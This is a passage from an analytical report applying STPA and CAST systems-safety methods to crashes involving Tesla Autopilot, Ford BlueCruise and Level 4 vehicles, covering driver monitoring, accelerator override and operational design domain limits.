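The timing is a separate problem. Bauchwitz and Cummings (2020), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions*, cite Tesla documentation in which the time allowed without hands on the wheel falls in a straight line from 60 seconds at 25 mph to 10 seconds at 90 mph. As a formula, with T in seconds and v in mph:

T = 60 − (50/65) × (v − 25)

At 70 mph this gives about 25 seconds, in which the car travels roughly 800 metres. Brown and the truck driver at Williston had at most 10.4 seconds to see each other. Even if the sensor worked perfectly, a driver who satisfied it and then looked down could miss an event of that length entirely before the next warning was due.

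Bauchwitz and Cummings tested three rented 2018 Model 3s in North Carolina in March 2020. One driver drove each car along the same 5.2 miles of interstate, in alternating directions, keeping his hands off the wheel until a warning appeared and then moving the wheel just enough to clear it. Warnings took a little over 30 seconds to appear on average in all three cars, and sometimes more than 40 seconds when slower traffic held the cars up. Two of the cars completed nearly every cycle of warning and response without trouble. The third failed to drive safely in seven of its 23 cycles, so the driver had to take over.

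In a second test, on a closed track, the cars drove at 25 mph towards a painted lane shift and a row of traffic cones, as at roadworks, while the driver pretended to be distracted. Two cars each steered round the cones in all ten of their trials. The third never did, and in seven of its ten trials it didn't sound an alarm either. Across all three cars, the driver got no alarm in 47% of trials, and in half of those the car steered round the cones on its own.

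Three hired cars are too few to represent a fleet, and Tesla has changed the software many times since. The test still shows that cars of the same model can differ a lot. An owner who learned what to expect from one of the two better cars would have had the wrong process model for the third.

A camera aimed at the driver's face can detect much of what a steering-torque sensor misses, such as a head bent over a phone. The software can then start timing when the driver's eyes leave the road rather than when the hands leave the wheel. General Motors' Super Cruise tracks the driver's head to infer whether the driver is watching the road. But a driver can look straight at a truck without thinking about it, or watch it carefully while believing the car will brake. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) points out that no system on the market can tell what a driver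 is thinking, only what the driver is doing. A camera also gives the driver no feedback about what the software has detected.

### What drivers learn from warnings

Mueller and colleagues, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT, studied how drivers change as they get used to the warnings. They analysed data from 14 people new to partial automation who each drove a 2020 Model 3 as their own car for a month. Cameras recorded the driver's face, the driver's seat, the display and the road. The cars also had a built-in driver-facing camera, but at the time Autopilot monitored drivers through steering-wheel torque instead.

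When the software detected no torque, it went through up to four stages:

1. A written message and a flashing blue light.
2. The same message with faster flashing and one short tone.
3. Two short tones.
4. A continuous tone while the car slowed down, followed by a *lockout*, in which Autopilot's steering stayed unavailable for the rest of the drive.

The software could skip stages. Over 1,233 trips, the researchers counted 3,858 reminders and 16 lockouts.

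In the second half of the month, drivers had learned to respond faster, so fewer reminders reached the later stages. They also spent more time looking away from the road and doing things unrelated to driving, and they set off more first-stage reminders. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the drivers had learned the sequence of reminders and how much time it left them for other things.

In control terms, the software was controlling torque, and drivers got better at supplying it. A manufacturer that tracked only the escalated warnings in its logs would have seen them fall steadily while its customers watched the road less. Anyone analysing a crash should ask which of these figures the company collected and whether anyone compared them with where drivers were looking.

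The decline in lockouts over the month is harder to interpret. Drivers may have disliked lockouts enough to change their behaviour, or they may have had fewer because they answered the earlier warnings faster. No comparison group drove a car without lockouts, so the study can't distinguish these explanations. The sample was only 14 drivers, 12 of them men, and all had an hour and a half of training, which most buyers don't get. Tesla also updated the software during the study, and the cars ran a dozen versions in total.

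Mueller and colleagues suggest that if drivers can learn a system's limits this quickly, better safeguards could teach them safer habits. This seems right, provided the safeguard responds to something close to attention. A stricter timer on the same torque sensor might mainly teach drivers to nudge the wheel more often.

### Putting the human into STPA

Ordinary STPA models a driver and a computer in the same way, each with a process model and a way of choosing actions. This lets an analyst show that a driver believed something false, but gives little help in explaining why. France added guidance for human controllers in *Engineering for humans*, a 2017 master's thesis that Leveson supervised at MIT. Analysts using her extension examine how the person chose an action, what the person believed about the system's state, behaviour or surroundings, and how those beliefs formed and changed.

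A driver using Autopilot can be wrong about the car's state ("the steering is on"), its behaviour ("it brakes for anything in front") or its surroundings ("nobody turns across this road") while being right about the other two. A driver who accidentally switches off the steering and thinks it is still on needs a clearer signal. A driver who expects the car to brake for crossing traffic needs a different remedy, because a display can show clearly whether the steering is on without showing anything about the brakes.

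France applied the method to four designs of an automated parking system, with different levels of automation, and compared how each would affect safety through the driver's behaviour. Supervised parking shows that more automation does not necessarily leave the driver with fewer ways to go wrong. If the car steers into the space while the driver works the brake, the driver has one continuous job. If the car brakes as well, the driver must notice when it fails to brake and step in quickly, and must also avoid stepping in when the car is working properly. The analyst must also consider the software's own braking commands, which can come late or not at all. The more automated design may well have more unsafe control actions to prevent. The number of these actions indicates how much design work is needed, but not how often drivers would hit another car.

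In a later MIT thesis, *Application of hierarchy to STPA*, Cabosky (2020) examined how much detail such an analysis needs. She analysed a Level 2 feature for highway traffic, proposed by the company Zenuity, at three levels of detail. She used the human-factors extension and concentrated on the interface between driver and feature. Each level produced significant insights into the design, so a team can start the analysis before the design details exist and refine the results as details are added.

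An analyst might apply this idea to Autopilot by starting with a diagram that contains only "driver" and "car". The analyst could then write that the driver does not take over when the car is heading for an obstacle, and require that the driver be ready. Splitting the car into steering and cruise control would add a case in which only one is active and the driver is wrong about which. Adding the pedals, icons and chimes would show which movement or signal could cause this confusion, and so suggest a change that an engineer could make.

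Both theses, written by students at the university where the method was developed, demonstrate that engineers can analyse supervised driving this way. Neither tested whether the resulting designs reduced crashes.

### Four unsafe control actions

Leveson's four kinds of unsafe control action apply to both loops in a Tesla. The hazard is the same as at Williston. The examples below are derived from the method and the evidence in this section. They cover, in order, a missing command, one given when it is dangerous, one that comes late and one that stops too soon.

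| Controller | Unsafe control action | Belief that could explain it | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Does not correct the steering when the car leaves its lane towards a barrier | The car has always coped with this road | The driver must watch closely enough to correct the steering in time |
| Driver | Presses the accelerator while looking away from the road | The car will still stop for anything in front | The driver must know which functions the pedal overrides |
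| Monitor | Warns the driver only after a hazard has had time to develop | Recent torque means that the driver is watching | The warning must come while the driver can still react |
| Monitor | Ends the warning when the driver nudges the wheel, though the driver is still looking at a phone | Torque means that the driver is watching again | The warning must continue until the driver looks at the road |

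In the third and fourth rows, the software's process model is wrong. The sensor determines that model, so an engineer can correct it with a better sensor or a different rule. Correcting a driver's false belief is slower and less reliable, as the 16 warnings in Brown's manual suggest.

### Mountain View, March 2018

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot left its lane on a motorway in Mountain View, California. It steered into the wedge of road between the through lanes and an exit, and hit a damaged crash attenuator, a cushion that softens the impact for cars that would otherwise hit the end of a barrier. The driver died. In a report adopted in February 2020, the NTSB named the driver's distraction by a game on his phone as part of the probable cause, and also found that Tesla's monitoring of his engagement was ineffective.

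The Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors repeats several of the NTSB's figures. The driver's hands were off the wheel for about a third of the time Autopilot was on. He received two visual alerts and one audible one, all some time before the crash. The system could wait three minutes without detecting torque on the steering wheel before alerting him. No collision warning sounded.

The monitoring loop's only measure of engagement was whether a sensor detected the driver's hands. It detected Brown's hands for about 1% of the time at Williston and the driver's hands for about two-thirds of the time at Mountain View. The comparison is rough because the software had changed between the crashes, but by this measure the Mountain View driver, who was playing a game, was far more engaged than Brown.

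The driver's control loop is more puzzling. He knew the car and the route well, and he knew that Autopilot had previously had trouble at this place. The Institute thinks that he over-trusted the system, and that each safe trip strengthened his trust despite the trouble. That may be right, but his process model was unusually accurate in one respect, because he knew where the car went wrong. He may have thought that Tesla had fixed the fault, or expected to look up before he got there, or lost track of where he was. Each explanation leads to a different remedy. The first would call for telling owners what an update has and hasn't changed, and the third for a warning tied to the place. Since nobody can ask him, an analyst should list all of them as open questions.

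The failures of the two loops were also related. The software was not treating the barrier as a danger, so it gave the driver no reason to look up, and he did not correct the software because he was not looking. Either a driver-facing camera that detected the phone or better detection of the barrier might have broken this deadlock.

The Institute objects to the NTSB's phrase "driver distraction". Distraction means something has drawn a person away from a main task, and the Institute doubts that driving was still this driver's main task. He had turned to the game voluntarily, and a car that steers itself makes that much easier. The Institute prefers "inattention", hoping the term will lead investigators to ask why he was not paying attention. It also disputes the NTSB's conclusion that his familiarity with the car played no part, since familiarity may have produced his trust.

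"Inattention" is a modest improvement on "distraction", which points investigators to the phone and to remedies such as blocking games in moving cars. "Inattention" leaves room for the car's design as a cause, but it still describes the driver, and an investigator could stop there just as easily. The Institute itself goes on to call the driver "neglectful" and says what he should have been doing, which is the language that a CAST analyst tries to remove from a draft. The second loop in the Institute's diagram is more useful, because it gives the car a responsibility that the car can fail to meet.

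### What 956 crashes can show

One crash can't show whether the same weakness occurs in other crashes. NHTSA closed its first Autopilot investigation in 2017 without finding a defect, but a later investigation, EA22002, drew on far more crashes. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the later investigation, analysts examined 956 crashes reported up to 30 August 2023. They set aside 489 because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated. They sorted the remaining 467 into three categories. The last column below is an interpretation of these categories in terms of the two loops, which NHTSA did not use.

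| Category | Crashes | Share of 467 | What went wrong in the loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle, though an attentive driver had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe | 211 | 45% | The driver was not supervising, and the monitor did not correct this in time |
| The car left the road after the driver switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 | 24% | The driver may have believed that the car was still steering |
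| The car left the road where grip was poor, for example in the wet | 145 | 31% | The driver used the system in conditions that Tesla advised against |

In the crashes in the second row, the driver's movement had turned off Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane. A better attention monitor would help only some of these drivers, because a person can look at the road and still not realise that Autosteer is off. Drivers who are already watching the road need a clearer signal that it has turned off, or a design that makes it harder to turn off by mistake.

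NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' systems. It concluded that Autopilot's strong control of the car and easy activation invited confidence, but its checks on the driver were weak. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings and controls.

These numbers can't be used to calculate how often Autopilot leads to a crash. The investigation covered about two million cars, but the summary doesn't give the miles they drove with the system on or include a matching group of drivers without it. Most of the sample also depends on who reported which crashes, since 421 of the 467 appeared in press reports or in reports under the Standing General Order, a 2021 NHTSA order requiring companies to report certain crashes. Of the 489 crashes NHTSA excluded, those with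 too little data could have fallen into any category. The 211 frontal crashes are 45% of the crashes NHTSA kept and 22% of those it examined, but neither figure is the share of all Autopilot crashes that are frontal.

The sample is better evidence of a recurring pattern. NHTSA found the same pattern in every Tesla model and every version of the hardware, so one faulty sensor or one reckless owner is an unlikely explanation. But this doesn't show that every driver in the first category had over-trusted the car. A finding of "adequate time for an attentive driver" shows that attention would probably have helped, but not why the actual driver was inattentive. Analysts need detailed studies of single crashes to learn why. NHTSA has begun almost 50 such studies of Tesla crashes since 2016, in cases where it suspected that driver assistance was in use, as Shepardson reported in *Tesla driver accelerated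 into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (2026).

*Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) presented NHTSA figures on 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. Despite the "L2-L5" in its title, the analysis selected crashes in which a Level 4 or Level 5 system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. The figures therefore provide little evidence about Tesla owners. The human supervisors were safety drivers, who sit in an automated vehicle to take over if necessary.

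Among cars and other light vehicles, the share of crashes involving an automated vehicle with no safety driver rose from 5% in 2021 to 89% in the first half of 2025. Where a safety driver was present, the yearly percentages imply that the software was still on at impact in about two-thirds of crashes. In many of these cases the software was probably doing nothing that the driver needed to correct, so the figure is not necessarily evidence of poor supervision. In 94% of the sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, for instance, the other vehicle hit the automated one, which was often standing still. Espeland describes the figures as purely descriptive and makes no safety claims from them.

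### When the driver presses the accelerator

So far, either the driver or the software has nominally been in charge of the car at any moment. But a driver who presses the accelerator with Autopilot on shares control, setting the speed while the software continues to steer.

On 25 April 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee was near the end of a drive of about 100 miles home from his office, in a Model S with Autopilot on and his foot on the accelerator. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that the car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked on the far side. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the Tahoe then struck two people, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The Tesla had been travelling at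 about 62 mph.

In August 2025, a Miami jury held Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that in February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla's appeal was still open in July 2026, when the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

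*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla's appeal, argues that McGee was driving, that he had overridden every safety feature in the car, and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs had said that the car lacked a limit on where Autopilot would work, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside its lane. According to the brief, none of these was standard at the time, and braking for objects outside the lane would have made cars brake for threats that weren't there, risking rear-end collisions.

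The claim about overriding every safety feature conflicts with the trial evidence. Marquette Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* (2026) explains that pressing the accelerator overrode the cruise control, which adjusts speed to the traffic ahead, but not Autosteer, automatic emergency braking or the forward collision warning. Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* notes that the car had correctly recognised the edge of the drivable space but gave no alert and did not brake. Mary Cummings, who had co-written the tests of the three hired cars, testified for the plaintiffs that she did not know why.

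The argument about industry practice is stronger, and it resembles the situation at Williston, where no manufacturer's automatic braking handled crossing traffic. It may determine whether the car was legally defective. It matters less in a CAST analysis, which looks for what would have prevented the loss, whether or not anyone sold it at the time. CAST also does not divide responsibility into percentages. Braking for phantom obstacles is a real drawback, and any recommendation about off-lane hazards has to account for it.

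The design problem is that a driver may press the accelerator either to go a little faster while leaving the rest to the car or to take over. If the software treats the press as a sign that the driver is alert, it will be wrong about a driver like McGee, who was feeling for a phone. The cruise control also stops slowing the car for traffic during the press, so the car depends more on the driver when it may have very little information about the driver's attention. A suitable constraint would be that, while the pedal overrides the cruise control, the car must either confirm that the driver is watching the road or make it unmistakable that it will not slow down by itself.

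On 19 June 2026, a 2025 Model 3 drove straight through a T-junction at the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and into a house, where it fatally injured 76-year-old Martha Avila. The NTSB's preliminary *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) states that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was doing more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI software, had likewise said that the driver "manually overrode self-driving".

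Police arrested the driver for manslaughter on 1 July (ABC News, *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house*, 2026). Avila's family has sued the driver and Tesla (The Next Web, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*, 2026).

The Katy evidence favours Tesla more than the Key Largo evidence does. On a long commute, a driver can unthinkingly form the habit of holding the pedal lightly to keep up speed. Pressing it to the floor on a 30 mph street is a much more drastic command, and the software did not give it. Marquette Law School still calls "overridden" probably at least somewhat misleading, because pressing the pedal at Key Largo left part of the system switched on, but it is unsure whether the newer system works the same way.

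An analyst would want the car's data to answer several questions before assigning the crash to either loop:

- **How long was the pedal down, and what was the driver doing with the brake?** People sometimes press the wrong pedal. The preliminary findings neither support nor exclude this.
- **Was the software still steering?** If it was, it steered straight on where the only road turned right.
- **Did the software detect the end of the road or the house?** If so, the next question is why it did not brake, or whether full acceleration cancels emergency braking.
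- **What did the car tell the driver?** A warning that he was accelerating towards an obstacle could have exposed a mistaken belief while there was still time to lift his foot.

The car's logs may settle most of these, but they can't show what the driver believed when he pressed the pedal. Only he could explain that, and he has good reason to say as little as possible while he faces a manslaughter charge. His situation illustrates Leveson's warning that blame makes people hide information.

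## Analysing the limits on where the system may be used

Driver monitoring helps protect against situations the software cannot handle. A manufacturer can also keep the software out of those situations by restricting it to its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for. For a system that cannot detect crossing traffic, such as the one in the Williston crash, the National Transportation Safety Board suggested a domain of limited-access roads, with software that cannot be switched on anywhere else.

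A STAMP analysis treats the operational design domain as a safety constraint, which is that the software must not drive where its designers' assumptions fail. The constraint has no effect unless it is enforced, so a CAST analyst asks who or what enforces it, through what actions and using what feedback.

### Manual, map and permit

The simplest way to limit where the system is used is to state the limits in the manual and leave the driver to enforce them. *Semi-Autonomous Vehicle Crashes* (Mersinger and Chaparro, 2022) lists the conditions Tesla gave for the Model 3. Drivers were to use the system on limited-access highways with clear markings and no cross traffic, and to avoid city streets, sharp bends and weather with poor visibility. The driver's control action is to leave the system off outside these conditions. The feedback is the view through the windscreen, which the driver has to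 compare with the list from memory.

Christopher Hart, a member of the NTSB's board, doubted that instructions in the owner's manual could limit where drivers used the system. In a statement attached to the Williston report, he wrote that very few owners read the manual, and even fewer people who drive someone else's car. Those who read it may forget it, or may want to test the car's limits. The wording was also ambiguous, since Tesla allowed "highways" and the road at Williston was arguably one. Mersinger and Chaparro add that drivers tend to learn about these systems from blogs, friends and family, and that a software update can make that knowledge out of date.

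A car can enforce the limit itself by comparing its position with a map and preventing the driver from switching the system on outside the permitted roads. General Motors' Super Cruise does this and works only on limited-access roads. Tesla's cars already had most of the necessary feedback in 2016, including satellite positioning, a commercial road map and a camera that read speed signs. Tesla used this information to cap the car's speed and, from September 2016, to adjust the timing of hands-off warnings. The control loop had a sensor and a process model, but no control action to make Autopilot unavailable outside the permitted roads.

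The process model was also not quite right, because it needed to include whether other vehicles could cross the road. Tesla's software classed the road at Williston as "preferred" and the previous road as "non-preferred" because only the Williston road had a central divider. A divider keeps opposing traffic apart, but a truck can still cross at a gap. If Tesla had confined Autopilot to preferred roads, Brown could still have used it at the junction where he died.

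Permits apply to companies rather than drivers. Some US states require a company to get a permit before it tests automated vehicles on public roads, and officials can refuse the application or later suspend the permit. Most of their feedback comes from the company itself. The NTSB (2021) found that Arizona had no safety-focused approval process when the Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe. The NTSB wanted states to require companies to submit a plan for managing the risks, and to have experts evaluate the plan before granting a permit.

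A car needs a map or some other means of staying within the boundary set by its testing permit. These permits do not cover ordinary owners using Level 2 systems. States traditionally oversee drivers and NHTSA oversees vehicles, so neither is clearly responsible for the use of driver assistance on unsuitable roads.

### The 2017 recommendation and the replies

After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six manufacturers (Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo) to build in safeguards that limit Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for. It asked NHTSA to develop a method of verifying that manufacturers had done so, and asked two trade associations to pass the message on to their members.

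By February 2021, the NTSB had rated Tesla's response unacceptable and the other five manufacturers' responses acceptable, though it had not closed the recommendation for any of those five. Tesla had told the NTSB that domain limits do not apply to Level 2 systems "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". That October, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Elon Musk that Tesla had still not responded to the recommendations (Krisher, 2021, *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*). Tesla had evidently explained its view to the NTSB without giving a formal reply. Several other manufacturers had answered quickly, according to Jalopnik's *Are The Feds Actually Thinking About Regulating Tesla?*

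Tesla's answer describes who is responsible, consistent with the definition of Level 2, but doesn't explain how the driver is to know what the software can detect. Tesla's engineers knew what it could detect, and the manual's list of conditions came from that knowledge. SAE's standard also treats a Level 2 system's domain as limited.

NHTSA (2020) set out its objections in a letter to the NTSB:

- The conditions include speed, road type, weather, light, traffic and the state of the road, and an attentive driver is supposed to manage them.
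- Level 2 systems differ greatly from one another, and manufacturers can change them with over-the-air updates.
- US law lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which must be objective and practicable. A standard covering all these systems would be extremely difficult to write, if not impossible.
- Some safeguards get in the way of testing others. If a car's system works only on mapped public roads, engineers cannot safely test its other limits on a closed track.

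NHTSA saw no practical way to create a single method covering every system and condition. It would instead rely on its power to act against defects.

The objection about test tracks is a good one, and fog would be hard to test anywhere. But the letter argues against verifying everything at once, and one limit is much easier to check. An inspector could drive to a road with side turnings, try to switch the system on and record what happens. The same test would work on any make of car, and NHTSA could repeat it after an update.

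NHTSA's power to act against defects is a weaker substitute because the agency generally uses it after problems appear. The NTSB called this approach misguided for that reason. In the same letter, NHTSA said it had not determined that a defect investigation of Autopilot was warranted, but it later opened one.

### Delray Beach, March 2019

At 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019, a truck pulled out of a farm's private road in Delray Beach, Florida, to cross the southbound lanes of US Highway 441. The truck driver slowed for the stop sign but did not stop. A 2018 Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot was approaching at 69 mph (111 km/h). The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* records that the car's 50-year-old driver, who died in the crash, neither braked nor steered away. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and coasted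 another 1,680 feet (512 m).

The NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations*, a list of its cases, notes that the sequence closely resembles that of the Williston crash. In both crashes, a truck driver failed to give way on a divided highway with crossing traffic, and neither the Tesla's driver nor its software reacted. IMPO's *NTSB Blames Drivers, Tesla, Lax Regulations in Florida Crash* quotes the NTSB as calling the later crash the third fatal one it had investigated involving overreliance on Autopilot and Tesla's design of the system.

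The car in the Delray Beach crash was a newer model than the one at Williston, and Tesla had tightened the hands-off warnings since then. Tesla had blamed a bright sky for the Williston crash, but the Delray Beach crash happened about half an hour before sunrise. Unlike a bright sky, a system that was not designed for crossing traffic can explain both crashes.

The most useful difference is how long Autopilot had been on. Brown had used it for 37 minutes. Overdrive's *Tesla sedan's Autopilot system was active at time of fatal crash*, citing the NTSB's preliminary findings, reports that the Delray Beach driver switched it on about ten seconds before the impact. For just under eight seconds before the impact, the car did not detect his hands on the wheel. Levin (2019) writes in *Latest Fatal Tesla Crash Involves Autopilot System* that his hands were not on the wheel, a slightly stronger claim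 than a torque sensor can support.

Eight seconds is too short for the monitoring loop. Under the timing Tesla documented for the Model 3s tested in 2020, a driver at 69 mph could go about 26 seconds without a warning. If the driver in this crash was looking away, a camera that warned after five seconds, as Ford's does, might have left him three seconds to react. A limit on road type would have acted earlier by preventing Autopilot from switching on, so he would have had to steer for those ten seconds himself. He might still have failed to see the truck, but he could hardly have kept his hands off the wheel for most of that time.

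The NTSB's finding of overreliance is also open to question, because ten seconds of use shows little about a driver's habits. An analyst would want data from the driver's earlier trips, particularly how soon he usually let go of the wheel and whether he had used Autopilot on this road before.

The NTSB named Tesla's failure to limit where the system could be used as a contributing cause, along with NHTSA's failure to develop a way of verifying such limits. Tesla's part is easier to establish because it could change cars already on the road with a software update, as it had in September 2016, and the crash happened on the kind of road where its own manual told drivers not to use the system. NHTSA contributed less directly. It had received the recommendation only 17 months before the crash, and a verification method alone would not have forced Tesla to change anything. A CAST analysis still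 includes NHTSA because it was the only federal body that could have compelled a change.

The table traces one limit, no crossing traffic, up through the control structure. The actions and feedback come from applying CAST to the case, and the last column draws on the NTSB's findings.

| Controller | Action that would enforce the limit | Feedback needed | At Delray Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Leave Autopilot off where vehicles can cross | View of side roads, and knowledge that the software may not detect crossing vehicles | The driver switched it on about ten seconds before the impact |
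| Car | Refuse to switch on, and warn the driver before a permitted road ends | Position, and a map that records side roads and gaps in the divider | The software allowed Autopilot on this road |
| Tesla | Put the refusal into the software and check that it works | Logs of where owners use Autopilot | Tesla stated the limit in the manual and left drivers to keep to it |
| NHTSA | Require the limit, test for it, or seek a recall | Tests of cars on sale, crash reports | NHTSA had no method of checking for the limit |

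Each controller may have counted on another to keep Autopilot off roads like US 441. Tesla relied on the driver, and NHTSA relied on an attentive driver and on manufacturers certifying their own cars. The driver may have assumed the road was suitable because Autopilot switched on, but he died in the crash and cannot be asked.

### Crashes inside the limit

A car can restrict its driving system to approved roads and still meet an obstacle the system cannot handle. Ford's BlueCruise allows hands-free driving only in "Blue Zones", limited-access highways that have detailed maps and meet rules on lane width and curvature. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes from 2024 in which Fords hit stationary vehicles on interstates. One person died in San Antonio and two in Philadelphia. The NTSB found that both Ford drivers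 were probably distracted and that the one in Philadelphia was also impaired by alcohol.

Both cars were on roads where Ford allowed hands-free driving. The weakness in Ford's limits was the speed they allowed. Hands-free mode worked up to 80 mph, but Ford had designed its cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, to avoid braking for signs and bridges. The cars were travelling at 74.7 and 72.4 mph. Emergency braking was unlikely to compensate, since Ford did not expect it to respond reliably to a stationary vehicle at highway speed in the dark. The Philadelphia crash also happened in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, and work zones do not in themselves switch off hands-free mode.

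A second BlueCruise mode requires the driver's hands on the wheel and has no restriction on road type. The Blue Zone map therefore determines only whether the driver may let go, and the software can steer on a road like US 441 whether or not the map includes it. Saying only that Ford "limits BlueCruise to mapped highways" would mislead an analyst about the control structure.

In April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds based on what each system can do. Its letters closed several older recommendations on data recording and driver monitoring, mostly replacing them with new ones, but did not close the two from 2017 on limiting use. In February 2021, the NTSB listed both as still open and the responses from NHTSA and Tesla as unacceptable. The 2026 investigation found that federal guidelines for building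 Level 2 systems were lacking overall, so nine years after the NTSB proposed the limits, manufacturers still decide whether to have them. Shepardson reports that NHTSA will review the new recommendations and has three BlueCruise investigations pending.

### The case against hard limits

Tesla and NHTSA both make a reasonable point about the driver's judgement, because a person can see fog, a flooded lane or a police officer directing traffic across the road, while a map may be months out of date. A hard limit also rules out roads where the system might help. For example, automatic steering could keep a tired driver in lane on a straight, well-marked rural highway with one farm track every few miles, where a truck might never cross in front of the car.

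How much a limit would reduce safety depends on how much safety Level 2 driving adds. The NTSB cites a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that compared Nissan and BMW models with and without Level 2 systems. All the cars had crash-avoidance features such as automatic braking, and those with Level 2 systems did not crash less often. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better. For now, a limit on road type seems mainly to make driving less convenient, especially as collision warnings and emergency braking can stay on everywhere.

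The driver's judgement and the map can also be used together. In bad weather, the driver should always be able to switch the system off, even where the map permits its use. Letting the driver switch it on where the map doesn't permit it is harder to justify, because the driver would need to know what the software fails to detect, and drivers don't learn that from smooth trips.

A more serious problem arises where the permitted road ends. If the automated steering stops there, the driver has to notice at once. A badly designed limit could cause the same confusion as switching off Autosteer by accident. The car should therefore warn the driver early that the permitted road is ending, and confirm that the driver is steering before it stops. Ford's BlueCruise has an advantage here because, when a driver accelerates past 80 mph, it changes from its hands-free mode to its hands-on mode and keeps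 steering.

### When nobody can take over

A Level 4 car has no driver to take over when it reaches the limits of its operating domain. In a US Department of Transportation study, *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) examined reports from companies testing automated vehicles in California in 2022 and 2023. They found that human drivers initiated 86% of disengagements, which occur when a test vehicle leaves automated mode. Some of these drivers were only being cautious, but a driverless taxi still needs another way to decide when to stop relying on the software.

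Yang, Di and colleagues, in *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*, propose a control structure for Levels 3 and 4 that gives this job to the software. They divide it into three controllers:

- The *strategic* controller decides whether and where to go.
- The *tactical* controller chooses manoeuvres, such as changing lane.
- The *operational* controller steers and brakes to follow the chosen path, without judging whether the path is safe.

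A passenger can ask for a destination, but the strategic controller must refuse any trip it cannot guarantee to complete safely. It must also keep reviewing that decision during the trip. If conditions change, it can end the trip and bring the car to a minimal risk condition. At Level 3, it can instead ask the user to take over.

This makes the domain part of a working control loop, but Yang and colleagues did not take the analysis very far. They applied the structure to a Level 3 motorway system, where a person could still take over, and reported 13 hazards. The ten unsafe control actions they list as examples all concern steering and speed, not starting or continuing a trip that the car should not make.

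Leveson's four kinds of unsafe control action can fill some of that gap. The strategic controller might accept a trip into an area with no reliable map. It might fail to end a trip when fog forms, or end it too late for the car to find a safe place to stop. It might also end the stop too soon, before conditions have improved. To prevent all four, the controller needs feedback about visibility, the map and the car's sensors for as long as the car is in service.

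Feedback about the edge of the domain is easy to lose. Khan and colleagues describe an earlier study of California disengagements from 2014 to 2018 that excluded cases in which the vehicle was outside its domain. That makes sense for a study of how well the software drives within its domain, but an analyst of domain limits would want those cases.

### Conditions that the list leaves out

Khan and colleagues also summarise a hazard analysis of a concept Level 4 robotaxi for use in and around cities. Its analysts used both HAZOP and STPA, and treated the whole vehicle as the system, including the door locks and electric windows. They identified 42 vehicle-level hazards in five groups: the three types of driving decision used by Yang and colleagues, physical hazards such as fire, and transitions of control. Analysts who examined only the driving software could easily have missed the risk of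 a fire or of a window closing on a passenger.

The summary lists possible faults in detecting objects, locating the car, planning a path and controlling the vehicle. It mentions an emergency management system, but no listed fault concerns what the car should do after hitting someone. The full set of 42 hazards may include that case. A reader who started from the operational design domain would probably not think of it, because Khan and colleagues describe the domain as the *locations* where a system can function.

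Yang and colleagues use a fuller description from NHTSA, which has six parts: physical infrastructure, operational constraints such as speed limits and traffic, objects, connectivity, environmental conditions, and zones such as school areas. A robotaxi that has just struck a pedestrian on a dry, well-mapped street, at a permitted speed and with a good radio link, can still satisfy all six. The pedestrian counts as an object, but the sensors may no longer detect a person who is lying against the car or underneath it.

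The list describes the car's surroundings, but the collision has changed the state of the car itself. Before the impact, the software could safely assume that its sensors were intact and that nothing was caught on the bodywork. Afterwards, either assumption may be false, as in the Cruise dragging of October 2023. The same problem arises when a passenger is halfway out of a door or a camera is covered in mud.

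The constraint should therefore allow the car to drive only while its own condition, and not just its surroundings, matches what its designers assumed. A suspected collision would suspend permission to drive until the software or a person had checked the car and the space around and beneath it. According to the NTSB, NHTSA's voluntary guidance on automated vehicles lists the operational design domain, the minimal risk condition and behaviour after a crash as separate items among 12. A company could address each item well without deciding whether a car that has just hit someone may still move.

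## Analysing a crash without a driver: the Cruise pedestrian dragging of October 2023

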